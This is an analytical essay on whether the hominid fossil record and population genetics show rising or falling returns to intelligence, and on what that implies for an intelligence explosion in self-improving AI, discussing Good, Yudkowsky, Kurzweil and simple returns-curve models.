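# Natural selection, reinvestment and what hominid evolution can show about returns to intelligence

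## What does hominid evolution have to do with self-improving AI?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which a machine designs a machine more capable than itself, the new machine designs a better one, and so on until the result far exceeds human intelligence. Nobody has yet observed a complete one, so people who argue about whether it could happen look for evidence in the growth of the world economy, the improvement of computer chips and chess programs, and the evolution of the human brain. Hominids are the members of the human lineage since it split from the chimpanzee lineage. Biologists now usually call them "hominins", but people debating AI still use the older word. So far as anyone knows, only natural selection has ever produced human intelligence from something much less capable, and fossils provide rough dates for the stages.

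### Good's argument and the question of returns

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking and then on early computers. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind.

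A few years earlier, Good (1962) had argued from evolution in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine to match a baby would cost many times more, but spending a small percentage on top of that would produce the equivalent of the baby Newton. People could then teach that machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He assumed that the longer evolution spent on a stage, the harder that stage would be for engineers, and much of the later debate is about this assumption.

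Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement might be so small, or take so much effort, that the next is smaller still, and the gains die away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, took this as the central problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how large the returns are when intelligence is used to design better intelligence, and whether they are large enough to sustain further gains. When he announced the work in *New report*, he asked whether the process would "die out or blow up".

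To make the question sharper, he borrowed a number from nuclear physics, but warned that he was not arguing by analogy. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons, and some of those split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces this way. Suppose k is 0.9 and 1,000 neutrons enter the pile. The next round has 900, the one after that has 810, and the rounds total 10,000 neutrons by the time the reaction dies out. If k is even slightly above 1, each round is larger than the last and the growth does not stop by itself. In the first human-made critical reaction, supervised by Enrico Fermi in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006, so the neutron count took about 1,150 rounds to double. It doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the pile down after twenty-eight minutes.

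How fast the reaction grows depends on the length of a round as well as on k. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile were "delayed", released by the later breakdown of fission products. The "prompt" neutrons, which fission releases at once, gave a k of only 0.9946, so the pile needed the delayed ones to keep going. Yudkowsky points out that if the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

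For a mind that works on its own design, k is loosely the amount of new design ability it gains from each unit of design ability it puts in. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". The usual argument for a fizzle is that most searches for better solutions become exponentially harder, so an amount of work w yields an improvement of only log(w). If the machine adds that improvement to its work and tries again, it gets log(w + log(w)), and the sequence settles almost at once. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round yields 6.908, the second yields 6.915, and later rounds don't change the third decimal place. In Yudkowsky's sketch of such a world, engineers can build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and human workers remain cheaper.

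If k is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion", which resembles the world economy of recent decades. Capable agents make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, so the total grows roughly exponentially. AI raises the growth rate gradually, because any single system contributes only a tiny fraction of all research. Yudkowsky attributes approximately this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but notes that Hanson has not confirmed the description. Combustion can still be fast, since Hanson has predicted a world economy that doubles in between a month and a year.

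A full explosion requires both a k well above 1 and short rounds. An AI that improves by rewriting its own software or renting existing computers can start the next round without waiting for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky treats all of these outcomes as points on a spectrum that reduces several separate quantities to one. He expects an outcome near the explosive end, and hominid evolution is the first evidence he offers for it.

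### The fossil record in outline

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated perhaps six or seven million years ago. The usual markers of human evolution since then are *Australopithecus*, *Homo erectus* and the living species, *Homo sapiens*. *Australopithecus* is a group of species that walked upright and had brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's, which is about 400 cubic centimetres. *Homo erectus* had roughly modern body proportions and spread from Africa across much of Asia.

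| | Earliest fossils | Latest fossils | Typical brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* | about 4.2 million years ago | about 2 million years ago | about 450 cm³ |
| *Homo erectus* | about 2 million years ago | about 110,000 years ago | about 950 cm³ (range roughly 550 to 1,250) |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years ago | living | about 1,350 cm³ |

These figures are all approximate, and a single new skull can move a first appearance by a hundred thousand years or more. The average for *Homo erectus* also obscures change over the nearly two million years the species lasted, since its early skulls lie towards the bottom of the range and its late ones towards the top. The three groups don't form a simple line of descent, because other species lived between and alongside them.

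Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* reports that hominid brain size changed little while upright posture was becoming established, four to six million years ago, and began to increase only with the ice ages, 2.5 million years ago. The article describes a fourfold increase, and Yudkowsky likewise says human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. The volumes in the table show an increase closer to threefold since *Australopithecus*.

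### The argument from the record

Yudkowsky points out that it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He puts the earlier interval at 3.2 million years and the later one at 1.8 million. The dates of first appearance in the table give about 2.2 million and 1.7 million years, so the later interval is shorter on both sets of dates.

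The prediction of a fizzle assumes that each further step of the same size takes some fixed multiple of the work the previous step took. Suppose the multiple is ten, the two steps are equally large, and natural selection works on the lineage at a constant rate. If the first step took 2.2 million years, the second should take 22 million, and *Homo sapiens* should appear about twenty million years from now. Even if the work only doubled, the second step would have taken 4.4 million years, which is longer than it did take. So if the steps were comparable and the selection pressure was steady, improving a hominid mind did not become exponentially harder as the mind got better.

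Yudkowsky had made the same point in an earlier essay, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. People often asked him what would happen if an AI needed exponentially more rewriting to make linear improvements. He answered that natural selection had exerted roughly constant power on the hominid line and had not seemed to need exponentially more time for each improvement.

In 2013 he combined this with the observation that people have since invented agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the low-level algorithms their neurons run. An AI could reinvest its gains in improving its own versions of all three. If it can do so, and minds do not get exponentially harder to improve, its abilities should grow much faster than those of humans have.

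The comparison assumes that the two steps between species were equal gains in intelligence. Palaeontologists did not choose species names to mark equal gains, so the second interval may be shorter only because the second step was smaller. The comparison also assumes that selection for intelligence did not strengthen over time. It may have, in which case a short interval could include a great deal of selection. Yudkowsky himself calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified" and gives a longer defence based on what diminishing returns would have looked like in the fossil record.

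### The objection

Even if the steps were equal and the pressure constant, the argument would have a more basic problem. It is about minds that improve minds, and nothing of the kind happened in hominid evolution. *Homo erectus* was presumably cleverer than *Australopithecus*, but it did not design its descendants. Mutation and recombination produced variants at random, and a variant spread if its bearers left more surviving offspring. A hominid with a better brain might find more food or raise more children, but this did not make natural selection any better at finding the next improvement to the brain. We therefore cannot infer a value of k for self-improvement from the fossils, whether above or below 1.

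Yudkowsky states the premise of this objection himself. In the earlier essay, he wrote that natural selection acts on genes, but genes do not generally improve natural selection. He allows a few exceptions, including the invention of cells, DNA and sexual recombination, and observes that biologists organise whole histories of life around them. In the 2013 report, he adds that no comparable innovation occurred during the evolution of mammals, so the character of the process stayed "essentially constant" throughout the relevant period.

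An *optimizer* is a process that finds rare, good designs in a large space of possible ones. Natural selection and human engineers are both optimizers. *Design effort* is the total work an optimizer has put into improving a design, and the *returns curve* relates that effort to the capability it has produced. In a *reinvestment loop*, the improved product does the next round of design, so its capability determines how fast further design effort accumulates. This definition covers both an AI that edits its own code and one that writes a successor. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, called the two "pretty much the same thing", arguing that there is nothing magic about the word "self".

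A father might, for example, give his daughter one reading lesson a day. The total number of lessons is the design effort, and the returns curve is a chart of how difficult a book she can read after ten, fifty or two hundred lessons. While her father does all the teaching, there is no feedback loop, because she gets one lesson a day however well she reads. Once she starts reading by herself, each book teaches her new words and helps her read more books, so how fast she learns depends on her own skill. Although the chart covers only the period when her father did all the teaching, it shows how much each lesson improved her reading and whether later lessons helped less than early ones.

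Human evolution was not an intelligence explosion, because natural selection, not the brain itself, drove the brain's growth. This is true even though brains tripled in volume within about two and a half million years and humans went on to land on the Moon. Writers on AI more often claim that human evolution is a precedent for a sudden leap in AI ability. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects that claim on different grounds. He estimates that human culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, and calls the path from evolution to human capabilities "a very bad reference class" for predicting what AI training will do.

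Yudkowsky's use of the hominid record depends on natural selection having supplied the design effort from outside, at a roughly steady rate. Elapsed time can then stand in for effort, and the fossils trace part of the returns curve without a feedback loop to complicate the reading. The constant optimizer makes the record usable as a measurement, though it also rules it out as an example of self-improvement. In the earlier essay, he complained that people who extend graphs of growth over time are drawing the wrong graph, and that they should plot optimization power going in against optimized product coming out.

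He then takes a further step, which he calls *folding in*. He keeps the returns curve as measured but lets the resulting mind supply the effort to improve itself. If the curve is straight or bends upward, Yudkowsky expects one of two outcomes. A mind too weak to make improvements that are significant compared with those of long-term natural selection gets stuck low on the curve, and a mind strong enough to start climbing speeds up as it goes. The fossils are evidence only about the shape of the curve. They don't show how much design effort a mind of a given ability can supply, because no hominid ever supplied any to its own brain. Yudkowsky wrote in the earlier essay that such analogies are "at best good for qualitative predictions".

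## Why is natural selection not a reinvestment loop?

Hominid evolution would have been a reinvestment loop only if cleverer hominids had made natural selection better at improving hominids. Biologists commonly break selection down into variation (individuals differ), inheritance (offspring resemble their parents) and differential reproduction (some individuals leave more offspring than others). Any population with these three features will evolve, and greater intelligence could in principle create a loop by acting on any of them.

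### Does a cleverer animal improve the search?

Variation comes from mutation, which is mostly errors in copying DNA, and from recombination, which shuffles the parents' genes when eggs and sperm form. Neither depends on how well an animal thinks. A hominid who could plan a week's foraging had no more control over the copying errors in her eggs than a lizard has. Nor did mutations that improved the brain become more likely because earlier ones had helped. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates how rarely a particular useful mutation occurs. If one DNA letter in a hundred million changes per generation and the population is a million, a useful mutation that is lost may take a hundred generations to occur again, and greater intelligence would not shorten that time.

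Genetic inheritance passes on what is in the parents' eggs and sperm, but not what the parents have learned. A cat learns throughout its life, and that learning is lost when it dies. Hominids could teach their children, which cats do only a little, but teaching passes on skills without changing the children's genes. Whether teaching started a separate reinvestment loop is a question about culture.

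Natural selection can favor intelligence, but greater intelligence doesn't make natural selection work better. Population geneticists have simple approximations for how selection acts on a new mutation. If carriers have on average 1 + s times as many children as everyone else, where s is the mutation's fitness advantage, the chance that it spreads to every member of the population, which geneticists call fixation, is about 2s. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the size of the population. A mutation with a 3% advantage, which is large, therefore has a 6% chance of fixation and needs about 768 generations in a population of 100,000. At twenty years to a generation, that is roughly 15,000 years. A mutation with a 1% advantage in a population of a million takes 2,763 generations.

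Neither formula has a term for how intelligent the animals already are. A mutation with a 3% advantage would take 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, whether the animals were *Australopithecus* or *Homo erectus*. Intelligence could still have changed N or s indirectly, by letting populations grow or by making survival depend more on brains, but only evidence from hominid biology can show whether it did.

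A useful gene's spread compounds because its carriers have more children, many of whom also carry the gene and have more children in turn. This is not reinvestment, because it only multiplies copies of one finished design. A million carriers are no better at producing the next useful gene than a million animals without the first. Yudkowsky compares the spread to Henry Ford building one car, selling it, buying the parts for 1.01 cars and carrying on until he had a million. In a market, investors would have noticed Ford's profits and lent him the money for a factory, and rivals would have copied him. Genes have no investors or imitators, so they spread only as fast as their carriers breed.

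### Products and the protected level

In 2008, Yudkowsky separated the optimizer, which he called the meta level, from its products, which he called the object level. Before hominids, the optimizer was natural selection and its products were things like dinosaurs, butterflies and cats. The products were far more complicated than the optimizer. A cat's anatomy takes textbooks to describe, while natural selection can be summarized as "mutate, recombine, reproduce".

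He compared natural selection to an interpreter, a computer program that reads and runs other programs. Those programs can become very elaborate while the interpreter stays the same. Similarly, species can change enormously without altering the process of mutation and selection that produces them. An optimizer's *protected level* is the part of it that its own products do not alter.

In hominid evolution, the part that stayed protected and unchanged was the part that did the designing. An AI that rewrote all of its own software would also leave some things fixed, since it would still run on the same basic machine instructions and obey the same physics. But Yudkowsky argues that machine instructions and physics do not search for better designs, so they can stay fixed while the AI improves every part of itself that does.

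### Cells, DNA and sex

Yudkowsky's exceptions, cells, DNA and sexual recombination, did change the optimizer, and each affected a different part of natural selection.

Cells changed differential reproduction. Before cells existed, a molecule that helped make a useful chemical would have benefited its neighbours as much as itself. A membrane keeps the benefit close to the genes responsible, so those genes multiply more than others. DNA then changed inheritance because it is more stable than RNA, a related molecule that many biologists think came first, so cells can copy much longer instructions without ruining them. DNA also separates stored information from the machinery that acts on it.

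Sex changed variation by letting useful mutations from different individuals combine. In a population that reproduces by cloning, two useful mutations in different individuals have to compete. One line of descendants usually crowds out the other, and the losing line's mutation disappears until it happens to occur again in the winning line. If the animals mate, a single child can inherit both mutations. The optimizer itself has then improved, because it can produce more improvement in the same number of generations.

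These were real cases of products feeding back into the process that made them. Yudkowsky thinks a smart programmer would come up with ideas of this kind in the first ten minutes. He thinks they had such large effects because natural selection had started by accident and was extremely inefficient, so there was a great deal to gain. They were also very rare, and none came from thinking, since all three appeared in single-celled life, long before brains existed. So they are evidence that selection itself can improve, but not of what happens when intelligence is used to make more intelligence.

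Because such changes are rare, Yudkowsky splits the history of life into epochs. The optimizer works the same way throughout an epoch, so a single returns curve can describe it. When the optimizer changes, a new epoch begins and the old curve no longer applies. Hanson was wary of new abstractions like this one and wanted to see them work on familiar history before anybody relied on them for the future.

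The hominid argument requires the whole record to fall inside one epoch. Yudkowsky's 2013 claim that nothing comparable appeared during mammalian evolution seems right about the machinery. Sex is more than a billion years old, mammals are more than two hundred million years old, and the hominid line is far younger. Humans and chimpanzees still make eggs and sperm by the same steps. The claim would be wrong if it meant that evolution runs at the same speed in every mammal. A mouse can breed at two months old and an ape needs about a decade, so mice go through many more rounds of selection per century. The argument requires only that the machinery stay the same throughout and that the pace stay roughly steady within a single lineage.

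### When one adaptation opens the way to another

Adaptations do build on one another. Suppose that gene B gives its carriers 5% more children, but only if they also have gene A. While one animal in a hundred has A, the average advantage of B is only 0.05%, and a new copy of B has a 0.1% chance of spreading to the whole population. Once every animal has A, B has its full 5% advantage, and a new copy has a 10% chance of spreading to the whole population. Something like this may have happened when hominids began to walk upright, because free hands would have made a brain that could plan a tool more useful.

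The spread of A made B a hundred times more likely to succeed, which is positive feedback. A changed which mutations were worth having, but it did not make mutations more frequent or better aimed, and it did not change the rule that links an advantage to a chance of fixation. Yudkowsky pictures a search that jumps from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near even better ones. He writes that "the jumper doesn't change its legs," even though the jumps lead to better and better places.

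The same thing happens to a girl whose father gives her one reading lesson a day. Once she knows the alphabet, a spelling lesson helps her far more than it would have before. Her progress may speed up for months, though she still gets one lesson a day. On a returns curve I = f(W), where I is capability and W is design effort, feedback among products bends the curve upward, so each further unit of effort adds more capability than the last. Reinvestment instead changes dW/dt, the rate at which effort is supplied.

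In a 2002 paper, Yudkowsky described hominid evolution as "weakly self-improving", because a roughly constant outside process was working on genes that helped one another. He kept the term "strongly self-improving" for a system whose improvements make the improver itself more intelligent. Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, a book on the computational basis of mind, responded that he doubted the distinction was real. He objected that evolution "evolves to evolve better". For example, it finds meaningful chunks and can then put them together in new ways. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes* (2006) by inviting Baum to think his neurons into running at 200 megahertz instead of 200 hertz, or to think his mind onto a hundred times as much brain.

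That is a fair reply about people, who cannot directly change their own neurons, but it doesn't address Baum's point about evolution. Some genomes are probably better arranged for further change than others. If one gene controls how long a region of the brain keeps growing, a single mutation can produce a larger region that still works. In a messier genome, the same result might take dozens of mutations at once. The genome is a product of selection, yet it affects what random variation yields, so the optimizer and its product aren't completely separate.

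But a loop in hominid intelligence would have required the arrangement of the genes to improve because the animals were getting cleverer. Baum did not argue that this happened. If the arrangement improved for some other reason, each generation of selection would have added more brain than the one before, and the returns curve would bend upward.

### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that evolution "applies positive feedback", since each stage uses the more capable methods that the previous stage produced. He concludes that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, speeds up exponentially. In his account, the first steps, such as primitive cells, took billions of years. The Cambrian explosion, when most of the main types of animal appear in the fossil record, took tens of millions of years,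 humanoids took millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands.

Kurzweil partly agrees with Yudkowsky. He says that DNA made evolutionary experiments faster and more powerful, and DNA is one of Yudkowsky's exceptions. But Kurzweil also credits the animal body plans established in the Cambrian with allowing organs such as the brain to evolve quickly afterwards. A body plan is a product of evolution, and it helped later mutations in the way gene A helped gene B.

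In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, a shorter statement of his view, Kurzweil writes that evolution works "through indirection", in that evolution created humans and humans created technology. In the step from biology to technology, one optimizer took over from another. Engineers produce new designs much faster than natural selection does, but natural selection went on at its old pace. Kurzweil's "positive feedback" therefore covers changes to an optimizer, improvements among its products and the replacement of one optimizer by another. Only a change to the optimizer could close a loop within natural selection.

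The shrinking intervals between evolutionary milestones don't show that natural selection is a reinvestment loop either. Feedback among the products of selection would also shorten them, even if selection itself stayed constant. The milestones also differ greatly in size. The origin of one ape species is a much smaller event than the origin of cells, and a list that ends with humans is likely to get more detailed towards the end. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that he was not sure the last seven million years of hominid evolution could fairly be called accelerating.

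Kurzweil writes the equations for his law in terms of computers. He assumes that computing power V is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. W is a stock of knowledge rather than a total of effort, but it plays much the same role. Both assumptions are reasonable as a first sketch, because engineers use computers to design better computers. His 2005 appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, repeats the model and adds that the formulas are "similar for other aspects of evolution".

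For hominids, the second assumption would mean that useful genes accumulated at a rate proportional to hominid ability. Kurzweil gives no mechanism for this, and the formulas for fixation don't contain one. His equations describe a real loop in computing, but he extends them to natural selection, where nobody has found the corresponding link.

### The same returns curve with and without a loop

Yudkowsky's simplest illustration of the difference is an investment in bonds. Someone who owns a bond and spends the interest receives the same amount every year, so her total interest after t years is y = mt, where m is the interest rate. If she uses the interest to buy more bonds, her holding grows at a rate proportional to its size, dy/dt = my, which gives compound interest, y = e^(mt). At 5% a year for a hundred years, she would receive five times the price of the bond if she spent the interest,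 while continuous reinvestment would turn one bond into 148.

A reader of the 2008 essay in which this appeared correctly objected that m can have any value, so the equation doesn't show whether growth is fast or slow until someone estimates m. At 1% a year, the holding takes 69 years to double, which is too slow to call an explosion.

The bond example also assumes that the hundredth bond pays as much interest as the first. Returns to design effort may change as effort accumulates, so we need a curve that allows for this. The following model is this report's own illustration, not Yudkowsky's or Kurzweil's. Let capability be I = W^a, where W is the design effort so far and a sets the shape of the curve. Each further unit of effort adds less capability than the last if a is less than 1, and more if a is greater than 1.

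Both versions start with W = 1, which makes I = 1. Without a loop, an outside optimizer adds one unit of effort per unit of time, so W = t + 1. With a loop, the product supplies the effort, so dW/dt = I. This is the simplest possible function for converting capability into effort, and others would give different results. Both versions begin at the same speed, so any later gap between them is due to the loop. The table also includes a logarithmic curve, on which adding a fixed amount of capability requires multiplying the effort.

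| Returns curve | Capability under constant effort | Capability with a loop | Constant effort at t = 10 | Loop at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I = 1 + ln W | 1 + ln(1 + t) | about 1 + ln t + ln(ln t) for large t | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| I = √W (a = 1/2) | √(1 + t) | 1 + t/2 | 3.3 | 6 |
| I = W (a = 1) | 1 + t | e^t | 11 | 22,026 |
| I = W² (a = 2) | (1 + t)² | 1/(1 − t)² | 121 | already infinite at t = 1 |

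When a is 1/2, doubling the capability takes four times the effort. Under constant effort, capability then grows as the square root of time. With a loop, it grows linearly, because the improving product supplies effort just fast enough to make up for the falling returns. Falling returns alone therefore do not stop a loop. For any a below 1, capability in the loop eventually grows as t raised to the power a/(1 − a). At a = 1/3 this is the square root of time, so growth still slows down. At a = 2/3 it is the square of time, so growth speeds up even though each unit of effort adds less capability than the one before.

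When a = 1, the two versions are Yudkowsky's bond with and without reinvestment. Kurzweil's basic model of computing also has reinvestment with a = 1, so it produces exponential growth.

With a = 2, capability already grows at an increasing rate under constant effort, as the square of time. The loop makes it grow much faster. At t = 0.5, capability is 4 with the loop and 2.25 without it. At t = 0.9, it is 100 with the loop and 3.6 without it, and at t = 1 the formula with the loop goes to infinity. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* includes the same equation, dW/dt = W², and points out that any power above 1 leads to infinity at some finite date. Kurzweil doesn't expect this. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and he thinks the data fit a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

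Yudkowsky starts from a version of Moore's Law in which human researchers double the speed of computers every eighteen months. If the researchers were programs running on those computers, they would think twice as fast after the first doubling. The second doubling would then take nine months and the third four and a half, and the speed would become infinite after thirty-six months. He doesn't believe this result, but he takes it as a hint that research would go substantially faster if researchers could use their results to speed up their own thinking.

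Even as a hint, it probably exaggerates the returns to research. As Yudkowsky himself notes, Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours into successive generations of chips. Part of the speed-up therefore came from extra effort, so each hour of research produced less than the doubling time suggests.

The prediction of a fizzle rests on the logarithmic curve. Unlike the machine in Yudkowsky's sketch, the machine here can keep working indefinitely, so its capability never stops growing, but the loop still adds little. After 1,000 units of time, capability is 10.1 with the loop and 7.9 without it. After a million units, it is 17.6 with the loop and 14.8 without it, so the loop's lead has fallen from 28% to 19%.

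A graph of capability against time therefore cannot show whether there was a loop. Capability could rise in a straight line because a = 1 and effort is constant, or because a = 1/2 and there is a loop, and the two values of a lead to very different forecasts for a self-improving AI. If hominid intelligence had risen in a straight line, someone who thought hominid evolution was already a loop would infer that a = 1/2 and expect the AI to gain ability at a steady pace. Someone who knew that the effort came from outside at a constant rate would infer that a = 1 and expect the AI's ability to grow exponentially.

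## What would the record look like if returns to design effort were falling?

Yudkowsky's argument from the fossil intervals depends on the two steps between species being comparable gains in intelligence. He replies to readers who doubt this that throat shapes, which bear on speech, and the tools and campfires hominids left behind look to him like steady or moderately accelerating progress. He gives no measurements of these. He also points to a chart of brain sizes, which needs its own interpretation.

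Yudkowsky's better reply is to ask what the world should look like if returns had fallen steeply. He borrows a game from the Center for Applied Rationality in which players imagine that cellphones work by radio waves on Monday and by magic on Tuesday, then say what they would observe differently on each day. In his version, selection for better thinking brings steady or rising returns on Monday and steeply falling returns on Tuesday. On Tuesday, comparable gains should take longer and longer, and several species should be close behind the cleverest one. He also argues from population genetics that evolution would nearly have stopped if each new mutation had come to matter very little.

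### Longer and longer intervals

A tenfold rise in difficulty would have made the second interval between species ten times as long as the first, but it was a little shorter. This looks like strong evidence against falling returns, though its strength depends on when we start counting the effort.

Natural selection has been working on animal brains for more than 500 million years, far longer than hominids have existed. The following calculation is this report's own. Suppose selection supplies one unit of effort every million years, and ability grows with the logarithm of total effort, as the prediction of a fizzle assumes. The total is 500 units by the time of the first *Australopithecus*. The step to *Homo erectus* adds 2.2 units, which multiplies the total by 1.0044. A second step with the same gain in ability must multiply the total by the same factor, which takes 2.21 million years. The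 second interval is only about 10,000 years longer than the first, and fossil dates are far too rough to show the difference.

Steeply falling returns would instead produce a tiny total gain. On the same curve, hominids' total gain over 4.2 million years would be less than one seven-hundredth of what animals gained between 1 million and 500 million years after brains first appeared. Nobody has a scale of ability that runs from worms to humans, but few people would put the difference between a human and an ape that low. So the better evidence against falling returns is that hominids gained so much in less than 1% of the time that brains have existed. The order of the two intervals matters more if we should start counting time from the first hominids, for example because selection had begun to work on something new, such as language.

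Intervals can also mislead because we only see a planet where intelligence did evolve. Yudkowsky imagines a crowd of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, though each lock takes longer than five hours on average. A few get lucky and open them all, and for those few, a lock that usually takes a hundred hours takes no longer, on average, than one that usually takes ten. If intelligence required several very improbable steps, the steps would look about equally spaced to the creatures who evolved, however much they differed in difficulty.

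Yudkowsky answers that very improbable steps would be spaced hundreds of millions of years apart across the history of life, so the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short for one to be likely. This is a good answer for the hominid record, but a very improbable step may still have come earlier, on the way to the first apes or the first mice.

### Rivals close behind

Yudkowsky thinks it would be "very surprising" to see a single intelligent species if returns were falling. His example is protolanguage, meaning words without much grammar. If returns were falling, full grammar should have taken much more design effort to evolve than protolanguage did. While hominids were slowly evolving grammar, chimpanzees should have caught up and started using protolanguage. He adds that millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over by having far better poison than the rest.

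The reasoning holds for two lineages under equal selection. Suppose one is ten units of effort ahead, and both then receive ninety more. The table, also this report's own, gives the difference in their ability before and after.

| Returns curve | Gap at 20 and 10 units of effort | Gap at 110 and 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| I = ln W | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| I = √W | 1.31 | 0.49 |
| I = W | 10 | 10 |
| I = W² | 300 | 2,100 |

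The follower catches up when returns fall, stays the same distance behind when they are steady, and falls further back when they rise.

Chimpanzees and hominids have been evolving for the same length of time since their last common ancestor, so a difference in effort can only come from a difference in selection. If a slightly more talkative chimpanzee had no more surviving children than its neighbours, chimpanzees would not have evolved protolanguage even if it needed very few mutations. They would then be far behind on every row of the table.

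Venomous animals are also a poor comparison because most of them don't compete with one another. A viper with better venom doesn't make it harder for a jellyfish to survive. A species that can plan, make tools and cooperate can move into many other animals' niches, so it is more likely to displace its rivals.

According to the ecological principle of competitive exclusion, two species living in the same way on the same resources cannot coexist indefinitely. In the 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, together on the same food, and one died out. The winner needs only a small advantage, so we might expect a single intelligent species to survive whether returns are rising or falling.

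For most of the record, more than one hominid species was alive at a time. A hundred thousand years ago, *Homo sapiens* shared the world with Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as those of living people, made complex tools and used fire. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, so *Homo sapiens* has been the only hominid species for only about the last 1% of the time since the first *Australopithecus*. Researchers still dispute how far competition, climate and interbreeding account for the Neanderthals' disappearance.

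These close rivals don't show that returns were falling, though. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* were close mainly because they had separated only recently. Their common ancestor lived well under a million years ago, so most of the selection that shaped one also shaped the other.

A follower can also catch up by copying. Yudkowsky says China's economy was growing at about 8% a year, compared with 3% for Australia's, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees could not import hominid genes, and he says hominids would not have pulled far ahead if their improvements had been spreading to other primates. This is another reason hominids had no close rivals, and it applies whether returns were rising, constant or falling.

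The existence of one intelligent species is therefore weak evidence about returns. The size of the gap between humans and chimpanzees is better evidence, but only if we know how much more selection for intelligence hominids went through.

### Could new mutations have come to matter very little?

Yudkowsky argues that the benefit of each new mutation cannot have become tiny as hominids grew cleverer. He relies on the formulas for fixation, in which a mutation with advantage s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of size N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage would take 875 generations, a figure *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* also gives. With a 0.1% advantage, it would take about 26,000.

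| Advantage (s) | Chance of fixation | Generations to fixation | Years, at 20 per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 17,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 26,000 | about 525,000 |

A mutation with the larger advantage has to occur about seventeen times, on average, before one copy succeeds, compared with about five hundred times for a mutation with the smaller advantage.

The formulas are approximations, but good ones for this purpose. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* tested the 2s rule by simulating a population of 250,000 individuals 200,000 times for each value of s. The results followed the rule closely when s was small and fell below it as s grew. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the general form as 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring. If a few animals have most of the young, chance matters more,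 and even a good mutation is more likely to disappear.

We can combine the two formulas to test the strength of Yudkowsky's argument. The calculations are this report's own. Suppose k useful mutations occur in the population each generation. About 2sk of them eventually reach fixation, and each adds about s to fitness, so fitness rises by about 2ks² per generation. If s falls from 3% to 0.1% and k stays the same, the rate falls by a factor of 900. A step that took 2.2 million years would take about two billion years. This is what Yudkowsky means when he writes that with strongly diminishing returns per mutation, "we wouldn't get much evolution, period".

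However, the formulas allow s to become quite small. About 85,000 generations passed between the first *Homo erectus* and the first *Homo sapiens*. In a population of 500,000, a new mutation can reach fixation in that time if its advantage is at least 0.03%, a hundredth of the 3% in the example. So time alone does not rule out a large fall in the benefit of each mutation. The argument also depends on useful mutations not having become much more common as their benefits shrank.

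### More children and better thinking

The selection coefficient s measures extra surviving offspring, not how much better the carriers think. A change's *cognitive return* is the gain in thinking ability it brings. Selection responds only to the change's *fitness return*, which is the gain in surviving offspring from that ability.

A mutation that improves memory by 1% might give its carriers 3% more children. Much later, another mutation might improve memory by only 0.1% but also bring 3% more children, because hominids by then live in groups where people share food with those who remember favours. Both mutations would spread through a population of 500,000 in 875 generations, so a geneticist who knew only how fast they had spread could not tell that the second had only a tenth of the cognitive return.

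Yudkowsky describes this loophole himself, using runaway sexual selection as his example. A preference for some feature in a mate can spread together with the feature, because children inherit both, and the feature can then become more and more extreme, as with the peacock's tail. If hominids all tried to mate with whoever seemed slightly cleverest, a very small cognitive advantage could bring many more children. Yudkowsky says that, to the extent this happened, we should lower our estimate of the benefits that would carry over to a machine. A machine working on how proteins fold doesn't get a disproportionately large reward for being only slightly better.

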